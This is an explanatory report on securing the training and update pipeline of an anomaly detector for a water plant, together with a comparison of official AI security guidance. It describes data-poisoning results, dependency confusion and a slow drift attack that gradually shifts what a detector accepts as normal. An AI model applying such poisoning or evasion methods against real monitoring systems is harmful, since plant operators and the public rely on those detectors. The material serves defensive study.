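A fallback limits the harm a bad model can do once it is running. Other controls reduce the chance that a bad model is deployed at all. They apply to the pipeline, the steps that turn recorded data into a running model and later replace that model.

Take an anomaly detector for a water plant like SWaT. Its training data come from the plant's historian, a database of past readings.

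| Stage | Asset | Attack | Control | Evidence to keep | Progress stops if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | List of hazards and data sources | An intruder uses a data path that nobody listed | Threat model with an owner for each source | Approved threat model | A source has no owner |
| Data collection | Historian records | Attack readings enter the archive as normal | Restricted write access, review against maintenance logs | Origin, time range and hash of each file | A file has changed or has an unexplained gap |
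| Training | Code, libraries and settings | A malicious library enters the build | Isolated build machine, fixed library versions | Library inventory, settings, random seeds | A second build gives clearly different results |
| Release | Model, scaling values and alert threshold | Someone swaps a file | Attack tests, two approvals, signature | Test results and signed training record | The model misses a staged attack that the requirements cover |
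| Deployment | Running detector | Someone loads a forged or outdated model | Signature and version checks, silent trial | Alarm log from the trial | Operators can't keep up with the alarms |
| Updating | New data and the previous model | An attacker slowly shifts what counts as normal | Quarantine, reference set, rollback | Which data trained which version | The new model fails on the reference set |
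| Retirement | Keys, accounts and archived models | An intruder uses a forgotten account | Revoked access, deletion of spare copies | List of what staff deleted and kept | Nothing else covers the same hazards |

### From the sensor to the training file

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, use STRIDE to look for attacks. STRIDE is a checklist of six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They check every data flow and data store against the list and rate how likely and how severe each threat is. In the water plant, one data flow runs from the historian to the training machine. A tampering entry for that flow might be that an engineer's laptop can overwrite last month's readings, and the control would be to give the laptop read-only access.

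Provenance is the record of where data came from and what has happened to them since. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a 2025 guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), advises developers never to overwrite original data, to give each source a trust level, and to control access to trusted and less trusted data separately. In one of its examples, an attacker edits a configuration file so that less reliable sources supply 70 percent of the training data instead of 50 percent. Checks on individual records don't detect this change because the records themselves are unaltered. Configuration files therefore need the same protection as the data.

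Data can also be wrong even when their provenance is accurate. Genuine, unaltered historian files may cover a week when an intruder was testing valves. A detector trained on them would learn the intruder's actions as normal, which can also happen with Kitsune. Somebody who knows the process has to compare the recording with maintenance logs and ask about anything unexplained.

### Eleven detectors trained on contaminated data

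*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* measures how much damage such records do. The researchers contaminated the SWaT training data in three ways:

- Random injection adds randomly chosen attack records, which the detector then treats as normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- Feature noise adds small random errors to some of the normal records.

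They did this with attack data equal to 1, 3, 5 and 10 percent of the size of the clean training data. For most of the detectors, 1 percent is about 46 minutes of attack data added to 77 hours of normal operation. The table shows each detector's F1 after clean training and after the worst of the twelve combinations.

| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Worst F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction error over 30 records | 0.88 | 0.44 |
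| Local outlier factor | Density compared with nearby records | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles to nearby records | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbors | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal records | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PCA | Error of a linear reconstruction | 0.81 | 0.77 |
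| Histogram detector | How rare each value is on its own | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based detector | Distance to groups of records | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits isolate a record | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Robust covariance | Mahalanobis distance | 0.73 | 0.60 |

About 12 percent of the test records belong to attacks, so a program that flagged every record would get an F1 of 0.22. The three worst detectors fell to about that level.

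Random injection at 1 percent was enough to cause most of this damage. It cut the nearest-neighbor detector's F1 from 0.848 to 0.335 and the LSTM autoencoder's from 0.881 to 0.440. A nearest-neighbor detector compares each new record with a handful of similar training records, so a few attack records among them can make an attack look familiar. PCA and the histogram detector summarize the whole training set, so 1 percent of bad records barely changes the summary.

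The experiment may exaggerate the damage because most of the detectors used a random split, which allowed injected records to come from the same attacks as the test records, sometimes only seconds apart. The detectors might still have flagged a new kind of attack. But the test was also lenient, because the researchers set every alert threshold with clean, labeled examples of attacks. A plant with a contaminated archive would probably have contaminated threshold data too, if it had any labeled attacks.

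A stable detector can also miss many attacks. The isolation forest's performance didn't drop in the worst case, but it missed 42 percent of attack records even after clean training. PCA missed 31 percent.

The contamination was also not optimized to do the most harm. The study cites earlier work by Rubinstein and colleagues in which poisoning distorted PCA-based detectors, so PCA's result here is better evidence of resistance to careless record-keeping than to a deliberate attacker. Feature noise had little effect on any detector, but the noise was only 15 percent of each feature's usual variation and had no consistent direction, whereas a patient attacker would push a reading the same way every time.

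A plant that can't verify its archive might reasonably choose PCA over a detector with an F1 of 0.88 on clean data. PCA also trained in 1.5 seconds, so the developers could easily repeat the experiment on their own data.

### Building the same model twice

Training also depends on code that the plant's developers didn't write. A dependency inventory, or software bill of materials, lists every library in the build and its version. When somebody discovers a flaw in a library, the operator can check the inventory to see whether the detector uses that library.

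An inventory doesn't show which libraries are malicious, though. In dependency confusion, an attack OpenSSF describes, an attacker publishes a package with a name similar to that of a company's internal package, and the build system downloads the attacker's package instead. The inventory would list that package like any other. A build machine that can install only approved packages from a local store would block the download.

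A build is reproducible if the same inputs always give exactly the same file. A second machine, run by different staff, can then repeat the training. If the two files differ, somebody may have tampered with one of the machines.

Neural networks are hard to reproduce exactly because training starts from random weights and parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. OpenSSF considers identical models unlikely in practice and suggests testing for approximate reproduction. For the water plant, the developers could require both models to give nearly the same scores on a reference recording. But this test would miss a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a particular input triggers, if the recording doesn't contain that input. A simple detector such as PCA should be much easier to rebuild exactly.

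### What a signature proves

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common type, always produces 256 bits, and changing a single weight in the model gives a completely different result. But a hash alone gives little protection if an attacker can replace both the model and the published hash. The developers therefore sign the hash with a private key, and the plant's computer checks the signature with the matching public key.

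A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the model works well. If 46 minutes of attack data had entered the nearest-neighbor detector's training set, the developers could have signed the resulting model in good faith, and it would have passed every check despite losing more than half of its F1. Anyone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures.

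An old model's signature stays valid even after someone finds a weakness in the model. *MLSecOps*, a paper from the telecom equipment maker Ericsson, therefore recommends blocking updates that would install old, potentially vulnerable models. According to the paper, a model that arrives separately, for example as an update, needs its own authenticity check, but one that is part of a product whose authenticity the plant has already verified may not.

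Signing works only if the receiving computer verifies the signature, as OpenSSF points out. It does not protect a detector that loads whatever file is in the right folder without checking it.

Zhang and colleagues also require a signed record of how each model was made, including the dataset versions, settings and training machines, with approval from a data scientist and a security engineer. In the water plant, the signature should also cover the alert threshold and scaling values, because an intruder who can raise the threshold can stop the detector's alerts without changing the model.

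OpenSSF suggests running the final test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement linking the model, the test data and the score. The signed statement prevents developers from misreporting the score, by mistake or on purpose, but it doesn't show that the test data resemble the plant.

### Release in steps

Once the model has passed attack tests like those described earlier, it can run in a silent trial beside the old detector. Companies with many sites usually release an update to a few of them first. A single plant can instead expand the detector's role in steps. Its alarms could go only to the engineers for a month, then to the operators, and only later trigger an automatic action. Each step needs a preset limit, such as five false alarms a day, and the detector goes back a step if it exceeds that limit.

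Rollback, or returning to an earlier model, requires the settings and code used with that model as well as the model file. The SWaT study rescaled every reading to a number between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the training data. If a tank's level ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 metres in the old data and from 0.2 to 1.0 metres in the new data, then 0.5 represents 0.50 metres on the old scale but 0.60 metres on the new one. With the new scaling values, the old model would process a level of 0.60 metres as if it were 0.50 metres. Developers should store the model, scaling values, threshold and feature code as one signed package.

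Rollback also conflicts with blocking old versions, because a block that stops an attacker from reinstalling a weak model can also stop an operator from reinstalling a good one. One solution is a signed list of versions that are still acceptable. The developers remove a version from the list when somebody finds a serious flaw in it.

### Adapting to drift without learning from an attacker

A detector that never changes becomes less useful as the plant changes. If a new pump delivers 10 percent more water, the detector may raise alarms for months about normal operation. Retraining on recent data fixes this, but it also lets anyone who can influence those data influence the detector.

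Suppose a tank's level averages 0.60 metres, and the detector raises an alarm if the daily average is more than 5 centimetres from the average it has learned. It retrains every month on the previous month's readings. An intruder with access to the controller's settings raises the water by 4 centimetres a month. Each step is too small to cause an alarm, and each retraining moves the learned average up to the new level. After eight months, the detector accepts 0.92 metres as normal. A fixed limit on the level would catch this, but many readings, such as a pump's vibration, have no obvious limit.

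The SWaT study trained its detectors only once, so it didn't test poisoning attacks on detectors that keep learning during operation. It cites two studies by Kravchik and colleagues of such attacks on industrial detectors.

The developers should compare each new version with the last one whose definition of normal operation a person checked. Comparing it with the version just before it would miss the intruder, because every step stays below 5 centimetres. A comparison with the checked version would catch the intruder in the second month, when the total change reaches 8 centimetres. It would also flag a genuine change of that size, which an engineer would have to explain before the detector could learn it.

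This comparison requires a trusted reference set that the detector's usual data feed can't alter. Zhang and colleagues call for a "golden dataset" of verified clean samples, equal to at least 10 percent of the training data. For a week of readings, that is about 17 hours, and the standby pump could easily not start in that time. Choosing records by operating state makes more sense, so that the set includes startups, cleaning and backup equipment. The set should also include staged attacks, since a model that accepted everything would pass a test on normal records alone. When the plant changes, somebody has to update the set and record why.

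Labels often arrive late. Investigators might discover in June that an intruder was testing valves in March. By then, three monthly versions of the model could have trained on those readings. Quarantining new data for 90 days gives investigators time to find such problems, but it also delays the model's adaptation to the new pump. Engineers could release some data early if a work order explains the change.

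If contaminated data get through, the previous version of the model may also be contaminated. Operators can use the training records to find and restore the last version trained only on data from before the contamination. Zhang and colleagues also want a "safe mode" model ready for emergencies. In the water plant, fixed limits on levels and flows could serve this purpose.

Attackers can also target drift alarms. OpenSSF describes an attacker who sends unusual but harmless inputs until staff ignore the alerts. Retraining until the alerts stop would be worse, because the attacker would then decide when the model retrains and on what data.

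### Retiring a detector

A retired detector may leave behind a network account, a signing key and several copies of the model. An intruder could use the account to read live data, or study the model to learn what counts as normal at the plant. The operator should revoke the account and key and delete spare copies, but keep the training records and alarm logs in case investigators need them.

Before the operator switches off the detector, somebody should check what depends on it. If it provides a tank's only overflow warning, the operator needs to put a replacement in service first.

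### Two guides compared

Zhang and colleagues' framework and the OpenSSF guide recommend many of the same controls but organize them differently.

| | Zhang and colleagues | OpenSSF |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | Planning, design, development, deployment | Nine, from planning to monitoring |
| People | Eight roles, including a business stakeholder who sets policy and a security engineer for the model's operation | Eight roles matched to stages, with a product security engineer at every stage |
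| Activities | Tasks for each role, and policies for a pedestrian detector | Threats, controls and open-source tools for each stage |
| Evidence of benefit | Experiments with four defences | Argument and examples |

Neither OpenSSF's guide nor Ericsson's paper gives a role to the plant's operators or process engineers, although OpenSSF says subject-matter experts should help judge suspicious data. Neither treats retirement as a separate stage. OpenSSF based its guide on Ericsson's paper, so their agreement doesn't count as independent support.

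Zhang and colleagues tested their framework on a model that finds pedestrians in street images. They combined adversarial training and distillation with early stopping, which ends training when performance stops improving, and CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into one another. The first two columns of results show the average miss rate, in percent, across several false-alarm rates.

| Condition | Without defences | With defences |
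|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.9 | 11.4 |
| 10 percent of training labels poisoned | 21.7 | 12.8 |
| One-step evasion attack | 35.6 | 14.9 |
| Poisoning and one-step evasion together | 46.2 | 17.6 |

The defences clearly helped against these attacks, though Zhang and colleagues don't report an attack designed for the defended model. They attribute the improvement partly to continuous monitoring and adaptation, but the experiment compared only the defences built into training. Adversarial training with early stopping sometimes worked as well as the whole combination. Nobody measured whether the eight roles, the signed records or the approval rules prevented anything. Those parts of both guides are supported only by argument, though the argument for some, such as checking signatures, is strong.

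The reported costs also come from the pedestrian detector:

- The average time to process an image rose from 39 to 47 milliseconds on a data-center graphics card.
- Monitoring took another 2.3 gigabytes of memory and 12 to 15 percent more processor time.
- Training levelled off after 320 passes through the data instead of 290 with moderate adversarial training, and after 450 with a stronger version. The stronger version also had a miss rate of 23.65 percent on convergence, compared with 11.3 percent without defences.

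Eight extra milliseconds would use up most of a 10-millisecond cellular control loop, but they don't matter to a water-plant detector that receives one record a second. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much staff time the pipeline takes, which may be a bigger burden than the delay for a small utility. They acknowledge that small teams may have to combine roles. If one person both trains and approves a model, the two-approval rule no longer protects against that person's mistakes.

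### Plants that rarely stop

Ericsson recommends flexible infrastructure, such as a cloud-based system, over traditional rigid infrastructure. Many industrial sites have little choice but to use rigid infrastructure. Suppose the water plant can restart its controllers only during two maintenance windows a year. A detector installed on a controller might go six months without an update, and by then its newest training data would be at least six months old. The developers should retest the detector on recent readings before switching it on.

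The detector is easier to update if it runs on a separate computer that receives a copy of the readings, because staff don't have to touch the controllers. If it has to run on the controller, the controller should have room for two models, so that staff can install the new one beside the old one during a maintenance window and switch back later without a restart. Staff also need a plan for a serious flaw discovered the week after a window closes, such as disconnecting the detector and relying on fixed limits until the next window.

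Equipment that lasts 20 years can outlive its software libraries, its signing keys and its vendor. The operator should keep an offline copy of everything needed to rebuild the model, and test the rebuild periodically. The device also needs a secure way to accept a new public key. Otherwise, nobody can update the detector if the private key is lost, and a stolen key remains usable until the device is retired.

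Some devices are too small for the full set of controls. Zhang and colleagues note that limited memory may rule out detailed logs and the statistics needed to detect drift, and suggest lighter versions that keep the most important controls. A signature check is worth keeping because the device runs it only when it loads a model. A nearby gateway can store the logs and run the drift monitor.

If a device can't check signatures, the gateway can check updates before passing them on. But an intruder who gets past the gateway could still install any model, so the device should also have a physical switch that blocks updates unless a technician is there.

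## What do official guidance, standards and law require?

Government agencies and standards bodies now recommend many of the controls described above, and from December 2027 EU law will make some of them compulsory. But most of these documents call for robust AI without specifying how robust it must be, so developers of very different detectors could all claim to comply.

### Guidance for industrial plants

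The most specific advice for plants is in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls industrial equipment. CISA wrote the guidance with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. They published it on 3 December 2025, and following it is voluntary. It has four principles:

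- Understand AI, including its risks, how developers should build it and what staff need to learn.
- Consider whether AI is suitable for the plant.
- Set up governance, including testing.
- Build in human oversight and failsafes.

Under the second principle, CISA advises operators to check first whether an established technology meets their needs. It also warns that large language models, which can invent plausible but false information, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". That warning doesn't rule out smaller models like the anomaly detectors tested on SWaT, and the agencies note that some industrial controllers already run such models.

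In a fictional example of how an operator might decide, the operator wants a model that predicts generator failures 30 days in advance. To succeed, the model has to cut downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent, and collecting its data may not use more than 80 percent of the network's bandwidth. But the example has no minimum for the share of failures the model must predict, and false alarms only have to be "rare". Elsewhere, the agencies advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of true ones, which is a better test.

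CISA recommends sending readings out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the network. This suits a detector that only raises alarms, but not a controller, whose outputs have to reach the pumps and valves.

For controllers, the agencies recommend limiting what AI can do without a person's involvement, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Nobody can approve a decision every 100 milliseconds, so in a fast control loop people can only set limits in advance and step in when the system reaches them. The agencies suggest safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors as triggers for intervention. They also want staff to practise checking the AI's output against other instruments or their own senses.

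Testing should begin on purpose-built equipment, then move to realistic systems with real hardware, and only then to the live plant. The section on testing doesn't mention attacks on the model. Red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, appears only in a later example about monitoring, which sets no minimum standard for it.

Operators should also set thresholds for returning to a system without AI, and their incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the model.

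CISA advises operators to keep refining their models with new plant data. This calls for more caution than the guidance includes, because it could help an intruder who slowly shifts what the detector accepts as normal. Validating the model in a simulator first, as the agencies also recommend, might not reveal the shift without a trusted reference set.

### What an inspector could test

Some of this advice is specific enough for an inspector to check:

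- Try to open a connection from the AI system into the control network. It should fail.
- Switch off the AI. The plant should keep running on conventional automation or under manual control.
- Pick one of the AI's decisions from the logs. The entry should show the time, the inputs and the output, and identify the AI as the source.
- Ask the operator to disable an AI feature that a vendor built into a device. The operator should be able to do this without the vendor.

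Operators can test whether they are following other advice only if they set their own thresholds. For example, a water plant could decide to fall back on fixed limits if its detector raises more than five false alarms in a day or misses a staged attack. CISA recommends such thresholds but doesn't suggest values or a method for choosing them.

Advice to make AI decisions understandable is even harder to test. The agencies themselves consider it an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for industrial plants.

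### The UK's principles

The *Machine learning principles* from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) apply to machine learning in any industry. They are voluntary, and the NCSC says they aren't a checklist or a way to grade a system. They don't specifically cover reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produced Aurora. The NCSC considers them a possible starting point for such systems but expects developers to need further security measures.

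The principles are strongest on planning for failure. Designers should work out what would happen to the whole system if the model's error rate suddenly rose, and how they would notice. NCSC points out that they can't rely on the model itself to flag the increase, and suggests rule-based controls outside the model.

The NCSC recommends trying simple models first, partly because a model too complex for its training data may behave unreliably on unfamiliar inputs. The SWaT contamination study gives this some support, as do elShehaby and Matrawy's results on network depth.

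For testing, the NCSC suggests automated tools such as CleverHans, a software library of attacks on machine-learning models. These tools make it easy to repeat known attacks after each retraining, but they can't replace an attack designed to defeat a particular defence.

The NCSC also advises developers to reveal no more of a model's output than users need. This makes attacks harder, but the NCSC acknowledges that some attacks work with only the model's final decision.

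The UK principles are more careful about retraining than the joint guidance. NCSC warns that untrusted sources may be able to change the behavior of a model that learns during operation. Developers should treat each retrained version as a new model and may need to test it as rigorously as the first release.

### NIST's finished taxonomy and unfinished drafts

In March 2025, NIST published the final version of its taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). It gives developers and operators a shared vocabulary but sets no requirements. According to Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025), NIST also cautions that defences are still developing.

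NIST's planned guidance for critical infrastructure is at a much earlier stage. Sheh and Stanley (2026) outlined it in *Concept Note* on 7 April 2026, and NIST has not yet published a draft. The guidance will be a profile, a version of NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework adapted to one field. The framework itself is under revision, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

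The outline is promising because it covers several problems that the joint guidance treats only briefly. One of its examples is a plant monitor hardened against adversarial inputs, with checks for conditions outside "verified regions of validity". Another is a robot with a deterministic fail-safe controller, much like the trusted controller in the Simplex architecture. Sheh and Stanley promise "measurable steps", but the outline contains no measures yet.

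Three other NIST documents could eventually matter to operators:

- NIST is revising its general guide to OT security. In January 2026 it planned to add advice on machine learning and anomaly detection, as Jamison (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Comments on OT Cybersecurity Guide Update*, reported. But the September announcement of NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) doesn't mention AI among the main changes. Comments on the draft are due by 30 November 2026.
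- A draft profile on cyber security and AI assigns each security goal a priority from 1 to 3, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. NIST released this preliminary version in December 2025 and planned a fuller public draft.
- A draft framework for evaluating AI systems, called TEVV-Athlon, was open for comment until 6 October 2026, according to NIST.

Newer versions of these documents may use different terms. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The new term covers the same technologies, including small anomaly detectors.

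### A European standard

ETSI, a European standards body, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) as a European standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

The standard has 13 principles that cover a system's life from design to disposal. It assigns duties to developers, the organizations that run the system, and data custodians, who control the data. One organization can belong to all three groups, as a water utility would if it trained its own detector on its own records.

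In ETSI's wording, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Using the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory, but anyone who claims to meet it has to meet every "shall" that applies to them. Among other things, ETSI requires these groups to:

- check and sanitise data and inputs, and repeat this when they revise the model in response to feedback or continuous learning
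- publish cryptographic hashes of model components that they share with others
- test a system's security before release and again before deployment
- log what the system and its users do
- write and test a recovery plan

ETSI recommends, but does not require, several controls that matter for learned components: independent security testers, regular analysis of the logs for drift or poisoning, and a new security test after each major update. An organization could therefore collect logs, never analyze them, and still meet the standard.

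The ETSI standard's central requirement is that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". It doesn't specify which attacks, how large a change the attacker can make or how many errors are acceptable. A separate ETSI document gives assessors some further guidance on conformity.

The UK principles, the joint guidance and the ETSI standard agree on a lot, but they aren't independent. The NCSC helped write the joint guidance. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, ETSI built its standard on a UK government code of practice and earlier guidelines from the NCSC and CISA. CISA and its partners recommend an earlier version of the ETSI standard.

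### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only binding law in this comparison. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, they also need measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

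The duty falls mainly on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. A plant that builds a detector for its own use can also be a provider, and ETSI points out that an operator can become one by modifying a system it bought.

The Act generally treats a system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory recitals give water-pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component and exclude components intended solely for cyber security.

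A NIDS that only looks for intruders is therefore probably not high-risk. The classification of a water-plant detector depends on what its provider sells it to do. It probably counts as a safety component if it is sold to warn of overflows from any cause, including worn sensors, but probably doesn't if it is sold only to detect intruders, even though a missed alarm could let the tank overflow in both cases. Aurora only chooses a sending rate, which isn't normally a safety function.

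These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for safety components of critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts, that already fall under EU product-safety laws.

Two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been writing technical standards to support the Act. The European Commission proposed the postponement partly because these standards were delayed. Once the EU lists such a standard, providers that follow it can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers. EN 304 223 doesn't appear to have this status. The Estonian standards body's entry for it, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), gives "None" under directives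 or regulations. Without a listed standard, providers have to justify their own interpretation of "appropriate".

Guidance for a single industry can be more precise. A 2024 concept paper on machine learning from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, proposes monitoring whether a learned component's inputs stay within its operational design domain and telling users when they don't. An inspector can test this by supplying inputs from outside the domain and checking for a warning.

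### The documents compared

| Document | Force | Who acts | Input checks | Adversarial testing | Monitoring | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint OT guidance, CISA | Voluntary | Plant owners and operators | Log inputs, compare outputs with other sensors | Regular red teaming, in an example | Logs, drift, safe operating limits | Conventional automation or manual control |
| UK principles, NCSC | Voluntary | Developers and operators | Sanitise inputs, define what is unusual | Consider red teaming and automated tools | Review logs for suspicious queries | Plan for model failure, add rules outside the model |
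| Attack taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues | Reference work | Nobody | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |
| Planned NIST profile, Sheh and Stanley | Outline only | Operators, developers and suppliers | Harden against adversarial inputs | Rigorous testing, no details yet | Detect conditions outside the verified region | Graceful degradation, fail-safe operation |
| EN 304 223, ETSI | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Developers, system operators, data custodians | Required | Security tests required, independent testers recommended | Logs required, analysis recommended | Tested recovery plan required |
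| EU AI Act | Binding for high-risk systems | Mainly providers | No specific check | Tests against preset metrics | Automatic logs, monitoring after sale | Backup or fail-safe plans are one option |

### Robustness without a number

A requirement to "withstand" attacks does little to establish whether a system complies, as the two studies of the distilled jamming detector show. A developer could cite the high scores in the first study as proof of compliance, and an assessor could cite the later black-box attack as proof of the opposite.

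A testable requirement for a NIDS might be that it misses no more than one in ten password-guessing attacks while raising false alarms on no more than 0.1 percent of benign flows. The requirement would also state that the attacker may add up to 30 percent more bytes and 50 percent more time, and may send 1,000 probes beforehand. These numbers are only illustrative, but with a requirement this specific, two laboratories could run the same test and compare their results.

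A limit on false alarms that suits a NIDS may not suit the jamming detector, which is a good reason not to set one number for every system. But these documents could still require each developer to choose a limit and publish it with the attack used to test it.

The AI Act comes closest to this. It requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they set in advance, and to tell users what levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity they tested for. But providers can still choose a weak attack, like the ten-step one Nasir and colleagues used, and report a result that is true but misleads their customers.

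### What operators have tested

A Takepoint Research survey of industrial organizations about AI in OT security, published in July 2026, suggests that few operators have tested their protections enough to rely on them. Nozomi Networks (2026), which announced the results, sponsored the survey with BlastWave, another OT security vendor, and the trade publication Industrial Cyber. Nozomi also contributed to the joint guidance.

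Just over a third of respondents had controls to protect AI tools and models from manipulation, malicious inputs or tampering by suppliers. Only 7.6 percent were very confident in those controls because they had been tested. If that is a share of all respondents, it is roughly a fifth of those with controls. The share that ran tests may be higher, since some respondents may have tested their controls and been less confident in them.

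Only 11.9 percent had formally mapped which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation. Without this mapping, an operator can't tell which models need a fallback or which might be safety components under the AI Act.

The exact percentages deserve little weight because the sponsors benefit if operators worry about security, and the announcement doesn't give the number of respondents or explain how Takepoint chose them. But the sponsors also benefit from enthusiasm about AI, so they had no obvious reason to make its protections look weak.

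Manual fallback also looks doubtful in practice. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, describes an industry coalition's report that cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organization. Only 15 percent of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. Manual control might get the others through a short fault, but probably not through a wait of several months for the next maintenance window. To run the plant that long without the model, they would need conventional automation.
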